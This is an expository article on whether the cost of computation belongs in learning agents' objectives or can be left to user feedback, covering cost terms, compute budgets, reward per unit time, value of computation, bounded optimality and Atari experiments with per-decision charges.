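# Computational cost in the objective of learning agents, and whether user feedback can stand in for it

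## What does an agent's computation cost, and who bears it?

A learning agent is a program that improves its behaviour through experience. In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence most directly concerned with such programs, the agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. It then adjusts its way of choosing so that future rewards add up to more. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, give the usual formula for the quantity that the agent tries to maximise, the expected discounted return:

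G = E[R₂ + γR₃ + γ²R₄ + …]

Each R is the reward at one time step, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula omits the electricity, processor time and seconds that the agent uses to choose its actions. Two ways of choosing that earn the same rewards therefore score the same, even if one takes a hundred times as much computation.

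Orenstein and colleagues observe that learning agents typically do not need less computation as they get better at a task, whereas people need less mental effort for a task they have mastered. Engineers have mostly limited agents' computation by hand. Atari video games, a standard test bed, produce 60 frames a second, and before learning begins, the designer customarily sets the agent to process only every fifth frame. This makes it run five times faster and hardly hurts its score.

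An agent could also learn to use less computation, and its designer can encourage this in two ways. The designer can include the cost of computation in the reward, or leave it out and rely on users, who dislike waiting and will give lower ratings to an agent that thinks too long. Whether user feedback can replace an explicit cost term depends on what computation costs, who bears that cost, and whose wishes the reward expresses.

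### The designer's wishes, the agent's reward and the user's report

An agent's "goal" can refer to the designer's preferences about outcomes or to the objective, which is the quantity the designer uses to judge the agent's behaviour. These can differ, and the objective need not appear in the agent's code. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) place their utility function, which scores whole histories of the world, outside the agent. The function defines the designer's problem, and an agent can score well on it without representing it.

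*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents the designer's preferences as a function, r\*, and the reward the agent optimises as another, r̂, which only approximates r\* because preferences are complex and hard to specify exactly. Computation is easy to leave out of r̂. A designer who awards one point per correct answer probably didn't think about electricity, so its absence from the reward doesn't mean the designer considers it free. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose treating every designed reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

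*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines the claim that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received over time. It proves that a reward depending only on the latest experience can express a set of preferences exactly when the preferences meet five conditions. Four are the classical axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, which require, for example, that preferences never run in a circle. The fifth fixes how far a preference between two futures shrinks when the same experience comes before both. None of these conditions rules out a preference for less computation, so a single reward can express preferences that include it, provided they meet all five.

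Bowling and colleagues also distinguish the case where the agent holds the preferences from the case where a designer holds them and has its own experiences. In the second case, the preferences can depend on something the agent never observes. For example, the designer may read an electricity bill that the agent does not see, and the agent cannot learn from that bill unless somebody converts it into reward.

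User feedback covers ratings, votes and any behaviour that an operator uses to judge or train a system, such as leaving, continuing or switching to a rival. A rating records how one exchange went for one person. It becomes a reward only if someone uses it in training, and even then it may miss part of what the designer wanted. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, had this problem with ELVIS, an assistant that read people their email over the telephone and learned which style of conversation worked best. She needed a single number to score each finished call, and concluded that user satisfaction, task completion and the user's effort, measured in elapsed time or turns of conversation, were each inadequate alone. Satisfaction doesn't measure whether the system helped the user complete the task, which it must do to succeed. Effort varies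 with the system and the task, so a long call is not always a bad one.

### Four costs and the people who pay them

When an agent computes for longer, the most visible cost is the user's wait. Latency, or delay, is the time a user waits for a response, and the delay cost is what each second of waiting is worth to the user. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents built on large language models, distinguishes two measures of latency. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer, and it matters most when the user is watching the screen. The time until the complete response arrives is often more relevant for work that runs in the background. Russell and Subramanian give everyday examples of time with a roughly constant price per minute, such as consulting a lawyer or keeping a taxi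 waiting. They add that this approximation holds only for short times and small costs, since nobody can keep losing at a constant rate forever.

Computation also uses hardware and energy, which the operator (whoever runs the system) pays for first. Who pays in the end depends on the contract. If the operator charges by the token (a word or a piece of one), a longer chain of reasoning can increase the user's bill. Under a flat subscription, the operator absorbs the extra cost. Mohammadi and colleagues treat both latency and monetary cost as aspects of an agent's behaviour, but note that cost is "not directly observable by end-users".

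A processor that is busy with one request cannot serve another, so the cost of computation also includes forgone uses. The loss falls on whoever would have used the processor next. That may be the operator, who misses a sale, another customer, who has to wait, or the same agent. Orenstein and colleagues suggest that an agent that uses less computation on routine decisions could free processor time for planning. *PickLLM* (2024) presents a method for choosing which of several language models should answer a query. Its measure of latency can include the time that requests spend in queues, so one person's long answer may contribute to another person's delay. Hardware, energy and forgone uses together make up the resource cost of computation, whoever bears it.

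Finally, some costs fall on people outside the exchange. These external costs include pollution from generating the electricity and the delays that one user's request causes for other users. *PickLLM* gives accuracy, money per query and latency separate weights in its reward, and mentions environmental impact as something a designer could add. Without that addition, a query's emissions affect the reward only through its price. Computation can also harm others in ways unrelated to electricity use. *Miscomputing Ratio* (Larson and Sandholm, 2002) studies auctions in which bidders must compute to find out what an item is worth to themselves and to their rivals. It proposes a measure of the damage when each bidder chooses selfishly what to compute.

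### An assistant that can answer now or think longer

In an example with invented figures, an assistant can answer a question immediately or reason first. The immediate answer is worth 60 cents to the user. The first second of reasoning adds 16 cents, and each further second adds half as much as the one before. Waiting costs the user 3 cents a second. Running the machine costs the operator 2 cents a second in hardware, energy and forgone uses.

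| Seconds of reasoning | Worth of the answer | Less the user's waiting | Less waiting and machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 76 | 73 | 71 |
| 2 | 84 | 78 | 74 |
| 3 | 88 | 79 | 73 |
| 4 | 90 | 78 | 70 |
| 5 | 91 | 76 | 66 |

An assistant rewarded only for the value of its answer has a reason to continue for as long as any improvement remains. If its reward also subtracts the cost of the user's waiting, it does best to stop after three seconds. If the reward subtracts the cost of machine time as well, it does best to stop after two. The third second brings an improvement worth 4 cents to the user for 3 cents' worth of waiting, so the user gains 1 cent. But it also uses 2 cents of machine time, which leaves the user and operator together 1 cent worse off. Including any cost to outsiders could move the best stopping point earlier still.

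The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from one more computation, minus the cost of that computation. For the third second of computation, this value is positive if we count only the user's costs, but negative if we also count the operator's.

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes the same trade-off for an anytime algorithm, a procedure that can return its best answer so far at any time. In the book's example, the agent should compute for about 2.5 units of time. After 4.3 units, it would have done better to give its first answer immediately. According to the book, answer quality in real cases tends to rise in jumps, the penalty for waiting is rarely linear, and the agent does not usually know how much a little more computation would improve its answer. Deciding how much to think, and about what, is called metareasoning,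 and it also takes time.

### Should the reward carry the cost?

Orenstein and colleagues argue that because designers specify an agent's goals through the reward, the reward "should also provide the consequences of the agent's computational processes". Their example is a station that turns a solar panel to follow the sun. Its purpose is to export as much power as possible to the grid, but the computer that steers the panel runs on the same power. The reward should therefore be the energy gathered minus the energy the computer consumed. An agent rewarded only for the energy gathered would not be penalized for recomputing the angle many times a second. Such a cost term, an amount subtracted from the reward in proportion to the computation used, can take several forms, but the reason for including it is always the same. Without it, two courses of action that gather equal energy earn the same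 reward, even if one uses much more computation.

Russell and Subramanian trace the idea that an agent should account for the cost of its own computation to the statistician I. J. Good and the economist Herbert Simon. In 1971 Good described a kind of rationality that maximises expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs", and Simon wrote in similar terms in 1976. In reinforcement learning, *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) treats the cost of deliberation as part of the agent's "internal" environment, separate from the task's rewards. The designer can also choose independently how far ahead the agent looks when it weighs future computing costs.

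The solar panel is an unusually easy example because its computation and output are measured in the same unit. An assistant's designer has to decide how much improvement in an answer is worth a second of machine time, and may get this wrong.

Relying on user feedback is appealing because users know better than any engineer how much a delay matters to them. Someone with a taxi at the door minds an extra minute far more than someone who will read the answer tomorrow. If impatient users give low ratings or leave, a system that learns from their reactions should learn to hurry for them, without anyone having to specify how much each second matters.

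No author seems to have argued explicitly that user feedback makes a penalty for computation redundant. The closest thing to a defence is *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997), a method for evaluating telephone dialogue systems. It scores a conversation by its success at the task minus a weighted sum of its costs, which may include elapsed time, response delay or the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. To set the weights, the evaluator collects users' satisfaction ratings for many conversations, puts all the measures on a common scale, and uses linear regression to find how much each one contributes to the ratings. User ratings can therefore produce a penalty for time. For a system named TOOT, *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* (1999) fitted a formula in which elapsed time has a negative weight, a bit less than half the size of the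 weight on task success.

But these are costs the user experiences during the conversation, and they don't include hardware or energy. The method also produces a formula with an explicit term for time, and Walker later used such a formula as ELVIS's reward because she thought satisfaction alone was inadequate. The reliance on users is therefore better described as an assumption than as a doctrine. Anyone who trains a system only on user satisfaction and expects it to compute the right amount is assuming that the remaining costs are either negligible or already reflected in the ratings. That may be true under some conditions, such as when the user pays for every second of machine time and so bears the 2 cents in the example.

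Russell and Subramanian's standard, bounded optimality, does not settle the matter for either side. A bounded-optimal agent runs whichever program gets the best results in the world, out of those its machine can run. In their examples, computation counts against a program because time passes while it computes, so letters pile up at a mail sorter or a taxi meter keeps running. Accounting for these delays requires no separate term for computation. But a utility function over histories of the world can also include the power bill, and it should if the designer cares about the bill.

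If a program follows a fixed routine, its designers can weigh these costs when they build it. The problem becomes pressing once a system chooses how long to reason, because the reward then influences spending on every request. With a million requests a day like the one in the table, an assistant that follows its users' interests exactly would reason for a third second each time. Users would gain 10,000 dollars a day from that extra second, but the machine time would cost 20,000, a net loss of 10,000. Setting the wrong charge for machine time can be worse than setting none. If the designer set it at 6 cents a second instead of 2, the assistant would stop after one second, and users and operator together would be 30,000 dollars a day short of the best they could do, three times the loss with no charge.

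## How can the cost of computation be written into an objective?

A designer can make computation count against an agent by penalizing it, reducing the value of late results, limiting how much computation the agent can use, or judging the agent by how much it achieves per hour. In the formulas below, R is the reward the agent earns on a task, C is the computation it uses, and T is the time it takes. E again means the average over possible outcomes.

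| Form | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Subtracted cost | E[R] − λE[C], where λ is the price of one unit of computation |
| Time cost | E[U(a, T)], where the worth U of an action a falls as T grows |
| Compute budget | E[R], provided that C stays within a limit B |
| Reward per unit of time | E[R] / E[T] |

The subtracted cost suits the solar-panel station, whose computer draws on the energy it helps to collect, so C is the energy the computer uses and λ is 1. For an assistant, somebody has to set λ. In the earlier example it was 5 cents a second, 3 for the user's waiting and 2 for the machine.

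A cost term or a compute budget can count anything the designer can measure, such as arithmetic operations, memory or energy. A time cost and a reward per unit of time account for computation only through elapsed time. A system that runs a thousand processors in parallel for a second therefore incurs the same time cost as one that runs a single processor for a second, although it uses a thousand times as much processor time. Users who react only to waiting would also treat the two systems alike.

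The best way to compute also depends on how an answer's value falls with time. Russell and Subramanian work this out for programs built from ready-made decision procedures, each with a running time t and a quality q, which is the expected reward if its action were taken immediately. If each second of delay reduces the reward by the same amount c, the best program is the single procedure with the largest q − ct. If an answer keeps its full value until a known deadline and is useless afterward, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time.

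An unknown deadline is harder to plan for. In their example, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the agent then returns the best answer it has so far. Three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Running them in that order is worth 0.25 on average, even though the third can never finish. Running only the 7-second procedure is worth 0.21 on average, because it would finish in only three cases out of ten. If the agent had known that the deadline was exactly ten seconds away, the 7-second procedure would have been the best choice, worth 0.7.

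Russell and Subramanian put deadlines in the utility function, even though a deadline resembles a compute budget. An agent can keep computing past a deadline, although the result is then worthless, whereas it cannot exceed a compute budget.

### What one more computation is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the value of computation (VOC) its usual form in 1991, and *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates it. For an agent with beliefs b that is considering a computation c:

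VOC(c, b) = expected improvement in the decision − expected cost of computing

The improvement is what the agent can expect if it performs c and then continues optimally, and the cost includes any later computations it performs as a result. Stopping has a value of zero, so if the cost is subtracted from the improvement, the agent should stop computing and act when no computation has a positive value.

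Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which it knows is worth 10, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 6 or 13. B's expected value is 9.5, so without further computation the agent should take A. If it first computes B's value, it will take B when that value is 13 and A when it is 6, for an average of (13 + 10) / 2 = 11.5. The computation raises the expected result by 1.5, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1.5.

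The improvement comes entirely from the chance that the agent will change its choice. If B were worth either 6 or 9, the agent would take A whatever it found out, so even a very small amount of computation would be wasted. If B were worth either 2 or 17, its expected worth would still be 9.5, but the computation would now improve the result by 3.5. An agent should therefore compute most when its options are close in expected worth and it is very unsure what they are actually worth.

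The same arithmetic applies to acquiring information. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) credits Matheson with noticing in 1968 that decision theory could also govern the choice of what to compute, an idea he borrowed from Howard's theory of the value of information. But unlike ordinary information, computation can only reveal what already follows from the agent's knowledge. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) illustrates the difference with a safe. The safe contains a secret number worth a million dollars to the agent, and its combination has 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits of the combination carry no information about the secret number, so the standard calculation gives them no value. Yet learning them reduces the combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million. If the agent has time for only a million or so attempts,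 its expected winnings rise from about a dollar to the full million.

Halpern and Pass let the agent's utility depend on how it computes as well as on what it does. Information that makes a problem easier then has a value, and so does a faster computer.

### A price or a limit?

Game theorists have used both charges and limits to model players with limited computing power. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) traces the charges to Ariel Rubinstein and the limits to Abraham Neyman, who both wrote on the subject in the mid-1980s. Researchers in Neyman's line usually model a player as a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine is not charged for computing, but the number of states limits how much it can remember.

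Charges and limits can lead to similar behaviour. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that must guess which of two equally likely states the world is in. It can first read a series of signals, each more likely right than wrong. It receives 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, minus a charge c for each signal it reads. If each signal is right 70 per cent of the time, c is 0.02, and the agent has to decide in advance how many signals to read, it does best with five. It will then guess correctly about 84 per cent of the time. Two more signals would raise this to 87 per cent, but the extra charge of 0.04 would exceed the gain.

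An agent like this ignores everything after the fifth signal, so early evidence affects its beliefs more than late evidence, as psychologists have observed in people. Two such agents with slightly different starting beliefs can also read the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, because one becomes confident enough to stop before the evidence starts to favour the other conclusion. Wilson, whose work Halpern and colleagues review, found the same kind of polarisation in automata that face no penalty for reading evidence but have few internal states.

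In machine learning, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, choose a limit. They are interested in agents that keep learning indefinitely, and they propose this objective:

maximise lim inf (1/T) E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T] as T → ∞, subject to a computational constraint

T counts time steps, so the quantity is the average reward per step over an endless future. The "lim inf" takes the lowest value that the average keeps returning to, in case it never settles down. The constraint applies to each time step. Kumar and colleagues deliberately don't specify which resource it limits, because the scarce resource changes with the technology. It could be memory or the communication channels between processors. In their own analysis, they mostly assume one processor that can perform a fixed number of arithmetic operations per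 step.

The limit changes what the agent should learn as well as how long it should think. With unlimited computation and memory, an agent could retrain itself from scratch after every observation and never need to forget anything. Kumar and colleagues contrast this with an agent that predicts electricity prices in a world with two seasons. If its network is too small to store both seasonal patterns, it does best by relearning each one when that season arrives, even though the world as a whole never changes.

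They acknowledge a weakness in the objective. It averages over an endless future, so no finite stretch affects the result, and an agent that wastes its first 10,000 steps can score as well as one that doesn't. They suspect this matters less when the world keeps changing, because an agent that learns slowly then loses reward repeatedly.

For the electricity example, Kumar and colleagues also suggest a weekly budget of operations instead of a limit on each step. An agent with a weekly budget can use less computation on quiet days and more on difficult ones, much as it could if its objective included a penalty for computation.

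Suppose the limit applies to average use, so that the designer wants the largest E[R] for which E[C] is at most B. The method of Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for problems with constraints, combines the two into one expression:

L = E[R] − λ(E[C] − B)

The product λB doesn't depend on what the agent does, so for a given λ, maximising L is the same as maximising E[R] − λE[C], which is the subtracted cost with λ as the weight. Suppose a way of behaving is the best for some λ ≥ 0 and uses exactly B computation on average. Any alternative within the limit uses no more computation, so if it earned more reward, it would also score higher for that λ, which contradicts the assumption. The behaviour is therefore also the best under the limit.

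As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an assistant receives easy and hard questions in equal numbers. Each second of reasoning adds this many cents to the worth of its answer:

| | 1st second | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Hard question | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

If the assistant may use two seconds per question on average, it has four seconds for each pair. It should spend three on the hard question and one on the easy one, which adds 46 cents. Any price between 3 and 4 cents a second leads to the same behaviour, because a fourth second on the hard question or a second one on the easy question would cost more than it adds.

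With a hard cap of two seconds on every question, the assistant spends two seconds on each and adds only 42 cents, because it cannot move time from the easy question to the hard one. No single price produces this behaviour. To stop the assistant after two seconds on the hard question, the price would have to be above 6 cents, and then the easy question would get no time. The cap places a separate constraint on each question, and each constraint has its own multiplier, from 6 to 12 cents for the hard question and from 1 to 2 cents for the easy one, so a designer could imitate the cap only by charging different prices for different questions.

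Even a limit on average use can't always be enforced by a price alone. Suppose reasoning adds nothing to an answer's value for the first three seconds, then adds 40 cents in the fourth. The assistant will reason for four seconds on every question if the price is below 10 cents a second, and not at all if it is above. To average two seconds, it has to reason about half the questions and answer the rest immediately. Only at exactly 10 cents are both choices equally good, and then the price doesn't determine how many questions it should reason about. This can happen in practice because answers often improve in jumps, though the problem shrinks when the agent faces many different questions whose jumps come at different points.

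If the questions become harder, an agent with a fixed penalty per unit of computation will compute more, whereas an agent with a fixed average limit will become more selective about which questions it spends computation on. A penalty therefore suits an operator who rents computing power by the second, and an average limit suits one who owns a machine and can't extend it. A cap on each question makes sense if every late answer is useless, because an average limit still allows some answers to be late.

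A penalty on computation also requires an exchange rate between computation and reward, which the designer may not know. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues measure the costs of thinking and acting in the same units, but they point out that several planning systems have no exchange rate and maximise reward within a time limit. A time limit lets the designer avoid choosing an exchange rate but still implies one, because an agent that reaches the limit gives up whatever reward the next second would have added.

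### Reward per unit of time

Dividing reward by time seems to remove the need to set a penalty for computation or a limit on it, but it can favour fast agents that rarely succeed. In *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, Hernández-Orallo gives the example of students who have half an hour to do as many exercises as they can. A careful student finishes five and gets four right, another finishes 15 and gets ten right, and a third answers 5,000 at random and gets 50 right. They score 8, 20 and 100 points per hour, so the third student scores highest despite having learned nothing. Hernández-Orallo argues that any measure that keeps rising with speed has this problem, because a sufficiently fast agent can make up for an extremely low success rate.

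Dividing by the number of exercises instead of the time would rank the careful student first, but a student could then guess quickly until a lucky streak raised the average, and stop there to keep it. Hernández-Orallo deals with fast guessing by scaling rewards from −1 to 1 so that random behaviour earns zero on average at any speed. He deals with stopping by leaving out more of the agent's most recent results the longer it has been idle. Neither change removes every advantage an agent can get from timing its actions.

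Whether the guesser's win is absurd depends on what the exercises represent. Someone trying keys in a lock should work fast and accept the failures. But if there are only 15 exercises, a guesser who gets one in a hundred right will use them up in seconds and probably score nothing. Finishing early helps only if the agent has something else worthwhile to do with the time.

The assistant from the earlier example illustrates how reward per unit of time works in this case. Its answer was worth 60 cents with no reasoning, and 76, 84 and 88 cents after one, two and three seconds of reasoning. Suppose that reading each question and sending the answer takes another ten seconds, that more questions are always waiting, and that no other costs matter. The assistant then earns 6 cents a second if it answers without reasoning, 6.9 if it reasons for one second, 7 for two and 6.8 for three, so it should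 reason for two seconds to maximize reward per unit of time.

It would make the same choice if each second cost 7 cents, since extending its reasoning from one second to two adds 8 cents and extending it to three adds only 4 more. In general, if ρ is the highest rate of reward the agent can achieve, the behaviour that achieves it also maximises E[R] − ρE[T]. Maximising reward per unit of time is therefore equivalent to charging the agent for its time at its own best rate of earning. Economists call this charge the opportunity cost of time, meaning what the agent could have gained by spending the time on the best alternative.

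The price rises when the other work takes less time. If reading and sending took two seconds instead of ten, the assistant would earn the most, 30 cents a second, by answering every question immediately. That is the right policy if the supply of questions is endless. If questions arrive only once a minute, rushing through one leaves the assistant idle until the next, so the opportunity cost is zero. The only reasons to stop are then the user's waiting and the cost of running the machine.

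In *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to people. A person can usually do only one thing at a time, so every action, including a purely mental one, means forgoing all the others. They propose that mental fatigue tracks the value of resting, not the depletion of a resource such as glucose. Rest is valuable on their account because the brain can use it to replay past experience and improve later decisions. Boredom would similarly track the value of exploring something new. This theory of what the feelings are for is open to dispute, but it shows why an agent that can use a pause to prepare for later tasks still has an opportunity cost when nobody is waiting for an answer.

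### Does the agent need to see the cost?

All four forms describe the objective by which a designer judges an agent. It doesn't follow that the agent must receive the cost as part of its reward. Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality makes the gap clear:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that the machine M can run

V is the expected utility of what happens in the world when machine M runs program l in the environments E that the designer has in mind, and "argmax" picks the program with the largest V. A perfectly rational agent would respond to the world in the best conceivable way, whether or not any machine could do so in time. Russell and Subramanian illustrate the difference with chess on a personal computer. A program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it would lose on time. The bounded-optimal program is the one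 that gets the best results under tournament conditions among those that fit in the computer's memory, although nobody knows what it is.

When each unit of computation time lowers the objective by a constant c, the bounded-optimal program is the procedure with the largest q − ct, where q is the quality of its result and t is the time it takes. The procedure never has to calculate c, because the designer already accounted for it when choosing the procedure. Similarly, a thermostat maker who picks a cheap chip over an expensive one takes the cost of computation into account, and the thermostat does not have to represent it.

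Halpern and Pass include computational cost in the decision-maker's utility. In their framework, the decision-maker chooses the Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) with the highest expected utility. Utility depends on the state of the world, the input, and the machine's output and complexity. Complexity can mean running time, memory, program size or even how hard the program was to think of.

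In their main example, a person is asked whether a number is prime. A correct answer wins 1,000 dollars, a wrong one loses 1,000, and "pass" earns 1 dollar. Most people would pass on a large number. That looks foolish if thinking has no cost, because the person could work out the answer from the number itself. Once thinking has a cost, passing can be the best choice. The same reasoning applies to employees who stay in a health plan they are fairly happy with and never study the alternatives.

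If the decision-maker in this framework could choose a machine after seeing the number and knowing everything that follows from it, the best machine would always be one that prints the right answer and halts. That machine would use almost no computation, so the objective would leave out the difficulty of finding the answer. Halpern and Pass therefore let the decision-maker be uncertain about mathematical facts, including how long a program will run and whether its output is correct. This requires "impossible" states of the world, in which a number that isn't prime counts as prime. A similar problem arises when a designer penalizes a trained agent only for the computation it uses to answer, because the penalty leaves out the work of finding a good program, which was done during training.

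Adding a cost for computation can also leave a game without a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Economists rely on the result that an equilibrium always exists in an ordinary game where each player has finitely many moves. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) shows how this can fail, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which choosing at random has a cost. If your opponent chooses randomly, every move does equally well, so you may as well avoid the cost and always play rock. Your opponent can then beat you by always playing paper, you switch to scissors, and so on without reaching an equilibrium.

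Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) give a stronger reason to separate the agent's reward from the designer's objective. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, they argue that an agent with limited abilities can serve its designer better by pursuing a different reward. In their first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. When it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and it sometimes needs to look eight steps ahead to find a route to food. If it plans fewer steps ahead, it often sees no reward and wanders at random.

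Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a reward with two parts, one for eating a worm and one for doing something it hadn't done recently in the same place. The second part is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. They tuned the weights of the two parts by simulation, judging each combination only by the number of worms eaten. The new reward made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all or to one that could look eight steps ahead. At planning depths in between, it helped considerably, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

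In a second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but could see a worm only when standing on it. When rewarded only for eating, it ate almost nothing, far less than a bird moving at random. With the tuned reward, it ate about 0.075 worms per step, roughly two thirds of what an agent could achieve by keeping track of where it had already looked. The tuned reward put nearly all its weight on the bonus for novelty, which the designer didn't value for its own sake.

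These experiments show that a well-chosen reward can replace some computation. None of the rewards included a penalty for computation, so the experiments don't show whether a designer should include one. A designer who wants to save processor time might therefore do better with an agent that plans only a few steps ahead and gets a bonus for novelty than with one that plans deeply and is penalised for each step of computation. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the advantage of such a reward disappears for agents without limits, which could simply maximise the designer's own reward. The designer also has to find the right weights, which took Sorg and colleagues many simulations.

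Either an engineer or the training process has to compare programs by how much computation they use. An engineer who selects the program can do this without writing computation into the objective, but if training selects it, the training has to favour programs that use less computation. The designer can add a penalty for computation to the objective, or build a machine that cannot exceed a certain amount. A limit works without penalizing the agent for computation, but it gives the agent no reason to use less than the limit allows.

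### Deciding whether to think

An agent whose objective includes the cost of computation still has to work out whether the next computation is worth it, which also takes computation. Suppose that in the choice between A and B, learning B's value costs 1 and raises the expected result by 1.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If working this out costs 0.6, the agent ends up with 9.9 on average, less than the 10 it would get by taking A without thinking. It could first consider whether to work this out, but that would also have a cost, and the same problem recurs at every level.

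Lin and colleagues study this problem for agents that plan while they act, such as a rover on Mars deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches. At each step, the rover either follows its current plan or stays put and keeps planning. The value of computation is the expected total cost of acting now minus the expected total cost of planning first, so the rover should keep planning when the difference is positive. They prove that making this choice optimally is at most polynomially harder than solving the original planning problem.

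The result is hard to use in practice. The method in their proof runs the planner until it finishes and records every stage, so the rover has already done all the computation it was deciding whether to do. The rover would also need to decide how to divide its time between planning and thinking about planning, which Lin and colleagues describe as the start of an infinite regress. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) prove that choosing which deliberations to perform is computationally hard in three basic settings, which they say most real systems would have to include.

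One way to end the regress is to look only one step ahead and ask whether a single computation, followed by immediate action, would be worth its cost. This can fail badly. If learning B's value takes two computations at 0.5 each, and the first reveals nothing by itself, the agent will count a cost of 0.5 with no benefit and stop, even though the two together would have brought 1.5 for a cost of 1. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, show that the single-step assumption doesn't hold in general. Even so, their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions. Lin and colleagues make a similar assumption, but their agent repeats the calculation at every step, so it can still decide to think later.

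Another approach is to decide in advance how to divide effort between planning the computation and carrying it out, as in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990). Bounded optimality goes further and compares complete programs, including any rules they use to decide when to think. A program with an elaborate rule has to make up for the time the rule takes, and it may lose to one that always looks four moves ahead. This comparison stops the regress because the program doesn't have to justify its own rule; the designer or the training process judges the rule by its results.

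To work, a cost term must count everything the agent computes. If it counted planning but not the rule that decides when to plan, training could reduce the term by moving the planning into the rule.

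## What do agents do when they are charged for computation?

If a cost term works as intended, an agent trained with it should compute less where computation adds little and keep computing where it adds a lot. Researchers have tried cost terms with game-playing agents, programs that search before they act, and language models. An early method, Alex Graves's adaptive computation time, lets a neural network learn how many times to process an input before it answers. Orenstein and colleagues place it among methods that train a network to balance prediction accuracy against computation.

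*When Waiting is not an Option* applied a similar charge to agents that play Atari games. The agent chooses among options, which are learned routines that can each last many steps. Training subtracts an amount η from the game's reward only when the agent switches options, so the charge per step is about a tenth as large for an option that lasts ten steps as for one that lasts a single step. The agent therefore learns to switch only when another option is better by more than η.

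Without the charge, the agents soon switched at every step, which defeats the purpose of having options. With it, an agent in the maze game Amidar kept to one option along the corridors and switched at certain intersections. The experimenters tried prices up to 0.03, a range they chose to suit the scale of the values in these games. When the agent counted only the immediate cost of each switch, its final scores were:

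| Price of a switch | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate charge helped in all four games, but the results were erratic when the agent also took later switching costs into account. It scored 0 in Hero at a charge of 0.005 and 13,835 at 0.01, and it scored 8,700 in Asterix at 0.025 and 2,450 at 0.03. Such large differences between neighbouring charges suggest that chance strongly affected the scores. The charge also saved little computation, because the neural network still ran at every step to pick the next move and check whether the option should end.

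### A charge for each decision

Orenstein and colleagues let their agent skip computation by choosing both an action and how long to repeat it. The agent does almost no computing until that time is up. Their baseline is a Deep Q-Network (DQN), a standard agent whose neural network estimates the expected return from each available action. DQN makes a new decision every five frames, or 12 times a second. The new agent, Compute DQN, can hold an action for 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames, so it may make as few as 1.5 decisions a second. Each decision carries a penalty c because it requires the agent to process the picture, choose an action, store the experience and learn from it.

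The charge enters the rule by which the agent learns. Suppose that in situation s the agent chooses option o, an action held for τ steps, and ends up in situation s′. It then calculates the error in its earlier estimate, Q(s, o):

δ = (r₁ − c) + γr₂ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_τ + γ^τ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)

The rewards during the τ steps are r₁ to r_τ, γ discounts later rewards as before, and the "max" term is the estimated value of the best choice available at the end. Training raises Q(s, o) if δ is positive and lowers it if δ is negative. The charge c is subtracted only once, however long the action lasts. Holding an action for eight steps therefore incurs a charge of c, whereas choosing the same action eight times in a row incurs nearly 8c. If both earn the same points, the longer option ends up with the higher estimate and the agent prefers it. The agent needs no separate procedure for deciding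 when to think, because the charge is already included in the estimates it uses to choose actions.

Scores differ enormously between Atari games, so one price would not suit them all. Orenstein and colleagues set the price for each game from the performance of a fully trained DQN:

c = G / T

The charge per decision is c = G/T, where G is the total reward that DQN earns and T is the number of decisions it makes to earn it. If DQN were charged at this rate, its net return would be G − cT = 0. An agent's net return is positive only if it earns more reward per decision than DQN does.

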